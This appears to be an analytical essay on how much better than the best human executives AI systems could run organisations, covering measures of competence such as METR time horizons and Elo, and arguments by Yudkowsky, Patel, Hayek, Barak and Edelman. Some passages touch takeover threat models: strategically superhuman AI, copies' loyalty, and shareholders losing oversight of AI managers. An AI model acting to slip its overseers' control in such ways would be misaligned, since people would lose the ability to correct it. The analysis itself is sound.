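# How far AI could surpass the best human executives at running organisations

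## What top executives decide and how a gap in competence is measured

Chief executives decide where a company's money goes, which markets to enter and whom to put in charge, and they answer to a board of directors for the results. AI systems can now do parts of this work, and people who study them disagree about how much better than humans they could become at all of it. The question is how much better an AI system's results could be than those of the best human executive if it ran a company or another organisation with the same money, staff and authority.

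Some people think the gap between AI and the best human executives could be as large as the gap between an adult and a child. Others think extra intelligence helps only a little with long-term strategy, so even a far more intelligent system would do only slightly better. Still others argue that leading people takes more than good decisions, and that a system could decide brilliantly and still lead poorly. People on all sides often misunderstand each other because they have different tasks in mind or measure "better" in different units.

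### The work of a chief executive

The most detailed record of how chief executives spend their time is *How CEOs Manage Time*, by the Harvard Business School professors Porter and Nohria (2018). It covers 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each, at companies with average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. The executives' assistants coded their time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, which produced nearly 60,000 hours of data. Earlier studies covered very few executives or were brief. Henry Mintzberg's 1973 study covered five for five days each, and he concluded that "brevity, variety and discontinuity" characterise managers' activities (quoted in IESE, 2019).

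The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings, about 37 a week. By subject, reviews of business units and departments took 25% of working time, developing people and relationships another 25%, strategy 21%, organisational structure and culture 16%, and mergers and acquisitions 4%. The executives spent about 30% of their time with people outside the company's management, such as suppliers, bankers, customers and the board. They spent 36% of their time reacting to events.

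Across these categories, chief executives do five jobs: they allocate resources, choose markets, appoint people, negotiate, and respond to shocks. The hours spent on each job are a poor guide to how much it matters. Crises took 1% of working time, roughly eight hours in a quarter, yet Porter and Nohria think that a crisis can determine whether a chief executive succeeds or fails. They also stress that the head of a large company cannot make or even ratify most of its decisions, and has to use strategy, culture and procedures to shape what everyone else decides. Their sample consists of new chief executives of large companies who came to a Harvard workshop, and the study describes what these executives did without testing which of them did it well.

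### Five features of an executive decision

An executive decision is a choice that commits an organisation's money, people or direction, is hard to reverse, and takes a long time to show results. Much of an executive's week, such as giving welcome talks to new employees, falls outside this definition. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) draws on several decades of strategy research to name five features that make such decisions unusually difficult. A carmaker's decision about whether to build its own battery factory would have all five.

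The decision is complex and interdependent, because the factory's worth depends on which cars the company designs, what it charges for them and which suppliers it keeps. The stakes are high, since a failed factory could bankrupt the firm. The commitment runs over several periods and is partly irreversible, as the company can sell the building but won't get back everything it spent. Feedback is late and noisy: the factory takes years to open, and a recession in its first year could make a good decision look terrible. The decision also involves deep uncertainty, meaning that there are no clear precedents or rules from which anyone could work out the odds.

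Late and noisy feedback is the biggest obstacle to measuring an executive's competence. The decision horizon, the time between a decision and the point at which its success can be judged, may be five or ten years for a factory. Noise also means that a fair judgement needs many more decisions. Suppose an executive gets 60% of major decisions right, while a coin-flipper would get 50%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it takes about 190 independent decisions to tell the two apart, or nearly forty years at five major decisions a year.

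### Gaps, ranges and ceilings

The competence gap between two agents is the difference in the results they would get at the same task with the same resources. Resources must be equal because they affect results regardless of competence. An AI system without a budget or any authority cannot run anything, however good its plans are, and a mediocre executive with a monopoly may make large profits.

Two further quantities help to put a gap in context. The human range is the span from the weakest to the best human performance at a task. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. The human range is a poor guide to headroom, and the standard example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Small children often lose, so the human range is wide. But the game is always a draw if both sides play correctly, and anyone who has learned to spot threats and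 forks never loses. The headroom is therefore zero, because even a machine of unlimited intelligence could only draw against such a player.

Two players who never lose can still differ in how often they beat beginners, because one may be better at setting traps. The room for improvement therefore depends on the opposition, and this matters in business because rivals make mistakes.

Nobody has solved corporate strategy as mathematicians have solved noughts and crosses, so nobody knows how well it could be done. Someone who outperforms every predecessor proves that there was room to improve, but a long period without improvement could mean either that performance is near its limit or that nobody has found how to raise it. An intermediate possibility is diminishing returns, where each further unit of ability adds less to the result than the one before.

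### Units for a gap

Psychologists and economists usually express a gap in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far members of a group typically lie from the group's average. On a bell-shaped distribution, a person three standard deviations above average outranks all but about one in 740 people. Allen and McDonald cite an experiment by Csaszar and co-authors in which business plans edited by GPT-3.5, an early language model, were rated 0.14 standard deviations higher than the human versions. If both sets of ratings were bell-shaped and equally spread, a random AI-edited plan would beat a random human one about 54% of the time.

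Standard deviations show how unusual a performance is within a population, but not how much it is worth. If the standard deviation is 1% for warehouse managers' costs and 20% for investors' returns, a lead of three standard deviations means a 3% difference in costs but a 60% difference in returns. The size of the lead also depends on the population chosen. Chief executives have already survived decades of selection, so the same performance would give a different lead when measured against them than against all managers.

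Chess players use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It turns results between players into numbers such that a player who leads by d points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players score 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The scale has no top, which makes it attractive for comparing machines with people, but it records who won and ignores by how much. It also needs many contests under equal conditions, and companies don't play each other from identical starting positions. Two carmakers can both prosper. In noughts and crosses, any number of competent players would end up with the same rating, so a ceiling in the task becomes a ceiling in the ratings.

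Another approach is to handicap the stronger side until the two are equal. A chess master may give up a rook, and a company might ask how much extra capital a weaker manager would need to match a stronger one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has tried something close to this with its expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more for the money below that budget and less above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

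METR considers its human cost figure very uncertain, and newer models may well do better. Still, the result shows that who is ahead can depend on the size of the budget, and when it does, no single handicap describes the gap. The measure has a further problem for executives, because more money doesn't always make up for a bad decision. A firm that has chosen the wrong technology may just lose twice as much if it has twice the capital.

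Boards care most about the monetary value of replacing one executive with another. At a company with the average revenue in Porter and Nohria's sample, a 1% difference in revenue is $131 million a year. The same skill at a company a hundredth of the size would bring in $1.3 million. So this measure mixes competence with company size, and a tiny advantage in competence can justify a huge price at a giant firm. The measure also depends on what the company would have earned under the other person, which no one can observe. Researchers therefore have to use statistical methods to estimate the executive effect, which is the part of the difference in organisations' results that is due to who leads them.

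### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in AI uses the length of tasks. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid human experts to carry out a set of tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

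P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. This is Elo's formula again with the task as the opponent, on the assumption that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time.

When the paper appeared, leading models had time horizons of under two hours, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The models then became too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR (2026) reported in January that its enlarged suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a human eight hours or more. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons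 of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. This is a limit on what the test can measure, and it doesn't show whether there is a limit to how well the tasks can be done.

METR published a new version of its task suite, with longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimated most of the human times in the suite rather than timing people on those tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

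Probably little of this carries over directly to executive decisions. METR cautions that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are cleaner than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* builds a harsher critique on differences that the original paper had listed: a computer scores the tasks, no other agents compete or cooperate, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Executive decisions are the opposite in all four respects. Witkin's conclusion that the measure reveals almost nothing of substance seems too strong, since the same tasks do separate weak models from strong ones. But his objection does hold against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to run a company for a week.

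The units are also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

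The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's own use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in executive decisions is both. However, the judgement tasks were few, and models have improved on at least one of them. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, whereas every model of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

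The time horizon measures how long the work takes, while the decision horizon measures how long it takes to learn whether the decision was right. A board may decide to build a battery factory after a week of analysis and find out only eight years later if that was the right choice. Even if an AI system does the week of analysis perfectly, this does not yet show how well its decision will turn out over the eight years.

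### Why the measures disagree

A gap that is obvious on one measure can disappear on another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The estimates varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability was about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times higher. Some of that difference presumably reflects how the companies choose and grade their tasks, so the exact ratio deserves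 little weight.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains an index that combines many tests of AI capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of employees. Allen and McDonald found something similar for strategy. In a teaching simulation, several leading models of 2025 did worse than lighter models from earlier that year, despite scoring higher on other tests.

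Even with perfect data, the units would give different impressions of the gap, partly because of the number of decisions. Suppose an AI system gets 55% of comparable decisions right and a human executive gets 50%. On a single decision, with ties counted as a half, the AI system's expected score is 0.525, a lead of 17 Elo points that hardly anyone would notice. If a year of 100 such decisions is scored as one contest and all the outcomes are independent, its expected score rises to about 0.76, a lead of 200 points. In money, the gap for the year is the value of five extra good decisions, on average.

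That sum assumes the decisions are independent, and the first of Allen and McDonald's five features removes much of that independence. If all 100 decisions depend on one bet about battery technology, they are closer to a single decision, and the lead stays near 17 points. How far a small edge accumulates therefore depends on how the organisation's decisions are linked.

"Better than the best executive" can therefore mean at least three things. One is making better single decisions, which a researcher could test by giving an AI system and an executive the same file and waiting for the outcome. This meaning suits an AI adviser, which analyses and recommends while a human decides. Another is getting better results over a whole year, which also depends on execution, timing and the 36% of the job that consists of reacting. Here the fair comparison is with an AI executive, which sets the strategy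 itself and has the authority to carry it out.

Or it can mean building an organisation over decades. The executive then makes only a small share of the decisions that count, and people he or she appointed make most of the rest, using procedures he or she put in place. Porter and Nohria's chief executives, looking back after some time in office, most often regretted not setting high enough standards when choosing their direct reports. Such a mistake barely shows in the first year's accounts but may dominate the tenth year's. No AI system has run a company for anything like that long, so any claim about how well AI would do this, favourable or not, is a forecast.

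## The case that AI could far surpass the best executives

The belief that an AI system could run a company far better than any human rests mostly on general reasoning about minds and organisations. Two writers have set out arguments of this kind at length, and either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks that human thought falls far short of the best thought possible. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and economists on his podcast, thinks that a company of AI systems would have huge advantages even if each system were no cleverer than a talented person, because software, unlike people, can be copied by anyone with enough computers.

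### The village idiot and Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places the village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence, just to the right of a mouse and a chimpanzee, with a long empty line beyond them. In everyday life the two men seem to be at opposite ends of the scale, but both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The distance between them is therefore "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. By the same logic, the best chief executive alive is very close to an average one, and a machine could be far more intelligent than either.

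When Yudkowsky showed this drawing at the Singularity Summit in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged way off on the right. They may have had different scales in mind. Yudkowsky's scale measures differences in design, and a small difference in design can make an enormous difference to what someone achieves, which is what matters to a company. The drawing makes it plausible that much better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how much more money such a mind would make. Yudkowsky admits that the planet-sized brains he imagines at the far right come from science fiction.

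### The inference from evolution

A more useful argument for executives starts from what natural selection did and did not reward. It runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain for life in small groups of hunters and gatherers. Nobody left more descendants by being good at running a firm with 100,000 employees.
2. A mind shaped for one task is unlikely to be close to the best possible at a very different one.
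3. Boards choose executives from the human population, so even the strictest selection finds only the top of the human range.
4. Running a company is a task at which better thinking keeps producing better results.
5. Developers can build AI systems that think better about companies than people do.

If all five hold, there is a lot of headroom above the best executives and AI could use it.

The first step rests on the observation that large firms are recent, but it needs a qualification. Yudkowsky suspects that hunters used most of their brainpower to "cleverly argue that they deserve to receive a larger share of the meat". Executives also spend a lot of time bargaining, persuading and working out whom to trust. So the argument is stronger for deciding whether to build a battery factory than for talking a supplier into a lower price.

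For the second step, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) draws on psychology. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and many fail the Wason selection task, a simple logic puzzle, at the first attempt. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "great visible headroom for improvement over the human level of intelligence". These failures have been observed, but only in arithmetic and logic, and executives have had spreadsheets for decades. It is plausible that corporate strategy has similar headroom, but these failures don't show that it does. The same reasoning can also give the wrong answer. Natural selection never favoured skill at noughts and crosses, yet most adults can learn to play it perfectly, which leaves no room for improvement.

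The third step leaves out what executives learn from their predecessors. Once people had invented double-entry bookkeeping and discounted cash flow, every later manager could use them without having a better brain. Centuries of such inventions may have brought management closer to its ceiling than the human brain alone would suggest. A similar objection applies to intelligence in general. Humans may outdo chimpanzees because they crossed a single threshold, such as language or the ability to pass on knowledge, and there may be no further thresholds. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed thresholds but finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already crossed all the big ones, especially when people can't rewrite their own brains or expand them onto new hardware. His reply rests on a judgement about what would be surprising, which is weaker than evidence that another threshold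 exists.

He does have some evidence that additional intelligence kept being useful during human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had soon become worthless, improvements in the brain's wiring would have allowed it to shrink, and the body would have used the energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Instead, the brain grew, so better wiring seems to have made a larger brain more worthwhile. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but only over the range from apes to humans, and only where success means surviving children rather than profits.

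### Rich domains and efficient agents

The fourth step depends on the task. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work on AI safety to which Yudkowsky was a main contributor, calls a domain rich if more computing power would keep finding better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because a player can check every possibility. Nor is a problem like guessing a safe's combination, where there is only one good solution and a near miss gives no hint that it is close. But noughts and crosses becomes rich if a player is allowed to bribe or distract the opponent.

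Business resembles that last case. A company that can't beat a rival's product can buy the rival, sue it, hire its engineers or sell something else, and all of these involve human psychology, which Arbital counts as a rich domain. New companies also keep overtaking established ones, which shows that the established ones weren't at the ceiling. So the fourth step looks sound, though limited. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will be very capable but doubt that extra intelligence adds much to long-term strategy.

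However, a domain counts as rich even if the improvements are tiny. Imagine a company with a profit of $1 billion whose results depend mostly on recessions, wars and the weather. A perfect decision-maker with all the information available at the time might have made $1.05 billion. An AI system given more and more computing power would keep finding improvements, but together they would never raise profit by more than 5%.

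The usual reply is that people can't see how much room for improvement there is above their own level. Someone in the eleventh century could have looked at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner without recognising that it would cool a room, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. Executives might be equally blind to the best strategies. This is a fair warning against confident limits, but the example is better evidence of what a civilisation can achieve in a thousand years of research than of what an executive can achieve in five. Yudkowsky himself says that what mainly separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is time, because each discovery had to build on earlier ones. He thinks that even a superintelligence might take a while to build advanced tools if it landed in the thirteenth century without modern physics and chemistry.

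Arbital also uses the term "efficient" to compare two agents without knowing the upper limit on performance: "An efficient agent never makes a mistake you can predict." If a company's directors know that its AI executive usually pays about 10% too much for acquisitions, the AI isn't efficient relative to them, because they could improve its decisions by lowering its offers by 10%. If the AI is efficient, it still makes mistakes, but the directors can't predict in which direction, so overruling it won't improve the company's results on average.

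In principle, boards could test this by checking whether the decisions they overrule turn out better than the ones they let through. The feedback would be late and noisy, as it is for every other measure of executives. The test also wouldn't measure the size of the gap, since an agent can be efficient relative to another without being any better.

### Mr Humman's top tier

People who see no room above the best human performance may be like Mr Humman, a small-town chess player in Yudkowsky's (2025) story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Humman believes that anyone who learns the core ideas of chess reaches the "top tier", and that he has done so. When an International Master called Mr Assi visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of winning, which by the Elo formula would make his rating only 70 points lower than Assi's. Assi beats him while playing two other games and editing an essay.

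Afterwards, Humman attributes the result to Assi's speed. He can't see how Assi's moves could be better, since Assi used no idea that he hadn't heard of. He mistakes his inability to notice better play for evidence that there was none. A company's directors could make the same mistake. An AI executive might propose selling a profitable division based on twenty small judgements, each slightly better than a human's, and the directors might see only a familiar kind of decision that they disagreed with.

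Right after the game, Humman had also suggested that he and Assi play as a team, but Assi had declined. Humman later defends the idea with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A woman called Tessa points out that the law assumes trade costs less than it brings in. Assi would need longer to explain a position to Humman than to find a better move himself. If the gap between an AI executive and its human colleagues were that wide, human advice would be a waste of time.

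Several readers thought Humman a caricature, but the bigger problem is that it's unclear how far the story applies beyond chess. Assi tells Humman that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that one player can be better than another in that smaller universe. Outside it, he says, Humman surely knows many things that Assi doesn't. Tessa explains that a single rating works for chess because, if one compared two players' likely moves in every position, the stronger player's move would be better in perhaps 90% of them. Nobody has shown that better executives make better decisions this consistently. A brilliant cost-cutter may be hopeless at launching products, and a regional manager may know that a supplier is about to go bankrupt when the cleverest person at headquarters doesn't. The story refutes the idea that no one could be better than the best human, but it leaves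 open whether the gap in business is like the one between Assi and Humman.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

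Speed is the easiest advantage to observe. A human neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky calculated that an ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out about 10^14 steps one after another in a day. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would have made about 10^12 remarks, a hundredth as many.

But speed alone won't make a battery factory open sooner. If it takes eight years to find out whether the factory was a good decision, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait those eight years, the equivalent of 8,000 years of human thinking. Yudkowsky contrasts astronomy, where faster astronomers would still be limited by telescope time, with laboratories that close at night only because the researchers need sleep. Companies have both kinds of delay. Faster thinking can't make concrete set, regulators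 decide or customers change their habits any sooner, but a good deal of corporate business is only waiting for the next meeting. A fast system would probably gain most in a crisis, when a few hours can matter more than the rest of the quarter.

A chess game Garry Kasparov played on the internet in 1999 against a "World Team" shows both the promise and the difficulty of collective intelligence. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and around 5,000 voted on a typical move, with young chess stars suggesting options. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky notes that the team played far better than its best individual members could have, but still lost. He blames the way people combine their thinking, and expects AI systems to do it better. A vote can choose between two plans, but it can't combine the good half of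 one with the good half of the other. The game shows how poorly human thinking can scale with the number of people. It is therefore conceivable that copies of an AI system would scale better, but the game doesn't show that they would.

### A company of copies

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines such a collective as a company. He assumes a world where AI systems can do basically anything a human can, and he is only 25% confident that his essay roughly describes how such companies would work. His main claim is that AI could change how a whole company is organised, and that people who picture a very clever assistant for every employee are missing this more important change.

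Copying comes first. Training one excellent AI engineer may be expensive, but the company could then run a million copies with the same skill and experience. It could also copy a team that works well together and set it to a thousand projects. Patel's boldest example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy of every product, conduct all the negotiations and answer every customer. Patel thinks the company would then have no principal-agent problem, the conflict that arises when employees pursue their own interests instead of the firm's. (That holds only if the original wants what the firm wants and the copies stay loyal to it.)

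In the next stage, a central system, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", absorbs what every copy learns. Tesla already does something similar by training its self-driving software on data from millions of drivers. Mega-Sundar might also get far more computing power than any other part of the company, because its decisions are worth the most. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on it, partly to simulate how regulators and competitors would respond to different five-year plans.

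Finally, a successful AI company could be copied in full, and investors could then back the versions that did best. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, says the best corporations haven't copied themselves and taken over every industry because they consist of people. Franchises copy routines from one restaurant to the next, but they can't copy the founder.

These claims are not equally well supported. Copying already happens, since AI companies run many copies of the same model at once. Pooling experience works in some narrow tasks, such as driving, but nobody has combined the experience of thousands of AI managers into one that runs a company well. Simulating regulators and competitors over five years is a conjecture about what future systems could predict. It also isn't clear that $100 billion of thinking would buy much more than $1 billion. In the most pessimistic scenario Yudkowsky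 considers, results rise only with the logarithm of the amount of thinking, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and spending a hundred times more would add only two such increments. He doesn't believe in this scenario, but nothing in Patel's essay rules it out.

### One week's reports

The most concrete advantage in Patel's account is attention. He puts Google's workforce at 200,000. If Pichai worked 62.5 hours a week, the average in Porter and Nohria's study, and spent all of it thinking about employees one at a time, each would get about 1.1 seconds a week. If every employee wrote a 500-word page about the week's work, the total would be 100 million words. At 250 words a minute, Pichai would need about 6,700 hours to read it all, or roughly two years of working weeks.

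An AI system that read a hundred times faster would finish in about 67 hours, and a thousand copies sharing the work would finish in four minutes. Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, reading all the text would cost about $670.

Human chief executives don't face this pile alone. Thousands of managers read and summarise for them, so the comparison is between a hierarchy of people and a hierarchy of copies. The copies have to coordinate too. Some problems show up only when someone compares two reports, such as one about a new glue in one factory and one about a rise in returned phones in another country. The 200,000 reports form about 20 billion pairs. If a thousand copies divide the pile at random, each reads 200 reports, and only about one pair in a thousand ends up with the same reader, so the copies have to tell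 each other what they have found. If each summarises its 200 pages in one, the copy at the top still receives a thousand pages, and they may not mention the glue. A single copy could read the whole pile in 67 hours instead, but it would find the connection only if it still remembered the glue when it reached the report on returned phones.

Patel replies that AI systems needn't communicate in words. They could exchange their internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which a model encodes meaning, or engineers could write an insight directly into a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a note, however, he wonders whether AI companies would still want something like words, because stating a thought briefly forces the speaker to work out what matters. If he is right, even copies would sometimes leave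 out the glue. They would still probably lose much less than a chain of human managers, who forget things, protect their departments and have limited time.

### When every manager makes the same mistake

A thousand copies may also be wrong together. If n advisers make estimates whose errors have variance σ² (a measure of their typical size) and correlation ρ with each other, the variance of the average error is

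σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the advisers' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging a thousand estimates removes 99.9% of the variance. If ρ is 0.6, at least 60% of the variance remains however many advisers there are, so averaging a million of them would be worse than averaging two independent ones, which leaves 50%. The 0.6 is illustrative, but for identical copies with the same information, ρ would be close to 1. If the original AI manager overestimates demand for electric cars, so will every copy, and the company could build forty unneeded factories before anyone disagreed.

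Human managers aren't independent either, since many went to the same business schools and read the same forecasts. A company could also train its AI systems differently, give them different information or order some of them to argue against the plan. Once someone found a mistake, the company could correct it in every copy at once, whereas retraining 30,000 human managers takes years. But Patel's company is fast and unified because its managers all think alike, and the more they differ, the more they have to explain to each other.

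### Knowledge that stays where it is

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a more general reason to doubt that one mind could run a large organisation well. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy depends on the knowledge that people on the spot have of their particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this afternoon. Much of this knowledge is out of date before a central planner can collect it. Some of it is also tacit, meaning that people can't write it down. For example, a mechanic may know from the sound of an engine that it is about to fail.

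Patel's design answers part of this. If a copy of the chief executive works on every factory floor, the person on the spot and the central planner have the same judgement, and the copy can act at once without sending a report. With a microphone, it can listen to the engine too. Another reply is that managers already plan a great deal of economic life from above, despite the limits on what they can know. Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* includes a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from space sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of what the visitor sees is green, in the United States as well as in the Soviet Union.

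But a company's most valuable local knowledge often belongs to outsiders. A supplier knows the lowest price it would accept, and a customer may not know what she would pay until she sees the product. Communication between copies won't reveal facts that other people hide or haven't yet discovered. Patel accepts a version of this point. He agrees with Branwen that internal planning needs an external measure of success, which for companies is profit and loss, and that a company that grows too large may stop being guided by it. He also thinks the principal-agent problem would get worse between shareholders and their AI managers, because the shareholders would know almost nothing by comparison.

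### Strategy needs resources

Writers on AI safety sometimes call an AI system strategically superhuman if it is better than the best human teams at taking strategic action in the real world. The system has to both devise plans and carry them out, so an AI adviser whose recommendations nobody follows doesn't qualify, and neither does a brilliant system in a sealed simulation. A system on a laptop would qualify only if it had enough resources to compete with powerful groups of people.

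This is a sensible way to think about danger, but it combines skill with resources, which the competence gap treats separately. A comparison with equal resources would have to give the human chief executive Patel's $100 billion a year for thinking. She could then hire 200,000 analysts at $500,000 each, but would have only about 1.1 seconds a week for each of them. Equal budgets therefore don't remove the AI system's advantage in attention, because she wouldn't have time to take in the analysis she paid for. This is probably the strongest part of Patel's case, because it doesn't depend on AI being wiser than a good executive.

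Some people go further and expect superior skill to make up for a lack of resources. A superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving them a two-stone handicap, and Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI system might "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000". To reach even $1 trillion, it would have to double its money every day for thirty days, while other traders noticed and its growing orders moved prices against it. Go players can find out by experiment how many stones a stronger player can give a weaker one and still win, but nobody has established how much less capital an AI executive could have than the best human executive and still do better, or whether AI could yet do so with any less at all.

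## The case that more intelligence brings little extra in long-term strategy

Patel's company of copies owes its advantage to reading and thinking far more than any human could. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that this would help much at the top of a company. They are arguing against the fear that AI will seize control of the world, and use companies mainly as an example. They assume that AI will far outperform humans in many fields and that someone will build a system that can plan over years, but they still think that "an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO".

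### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits as soon as the work is done. Writing software, designing a bridge and choosing shares for the best return next week are all short-term goals. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can check its strength before anyone builds it. The head of a company who wants to raise its market value over the next decade has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

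The distinction between short-term and long-term works better for tasks than for professions. One reader of the essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, and that many executives only want to do well next quarter. A chief executive spends most of the week on short-term tasks by this definition, but the battery factory is a long-term one.

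### The two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both can use the best short-term AI for programming, design and marketing, so neither gains an advantage there. The firms then differ only in who sets the long-term strategy, and Barak and Edelman expect this to matter little.

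This is a better comparison than an AI system against an executive with no AI, since no board will face that choice. But it may hide some of the gap. One commenter on the essay at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, made much the same point about reading capacity as Patel. At Amazon, for example, an AI chief executive could take in data down to individual customers' clicks. A human who decides from a short summary knows far less than that AI executive would, and if her AI systems have in effect settled the strategy before she sees it, the firm hardly needs her.

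Barak replied that processing information isn't the bottleneck in such jobs. He could imagine an AI system ten times better than himself at proving theorems, but not one ten times better than Joe Biden at being president. He also noted that chief executives run companies even though they usually aren't the cleverest people there. This reply mostly restates his view, but it partly answers the second half of the dilemma, because a human could make a handful of large choices and leave thousands of small ones to AI.

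A footnote in the essay gives an example that fits its argument less well. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, its self-taught chess program, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If business went the same way, the firm with the human chief executive would keep up only for a while.

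### Strategies that nobody can explain

The essay also contrasts two ways of using AI for strategy. In the "AI advisor" model, the system simulates the effects of a decision and explains how the decision would improve some measure that people understand. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive would decide whether to do it. In the "AI CEO" model, the system picks a long-term strategy that has no short justification and pays off only if the company sticks with it to the end.

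This second kind of strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess. A program may give up its queen because it has found a good answer to every reply, to every reply after that, and so on. The only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would seldom work in business, where a customer, a court or a war can cause events that the strategy didn't cover. They also doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly, because people can't even agree on how good human chief executives were. They cite Jack Welch of General Electric, whose career remains hard to judge in hindsight.

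In the forum discussion, Barak illustrated this with an Amazon engineer. The engineer can propose code that makes the website faster by a stated amount, and a manager can check the claim without understanding the code. But if the engineer proposes a strategy that predicts how rivals will respond, how Amazon will respond to them, and so on until Amazon dominates the market, the manager has nothing to check.

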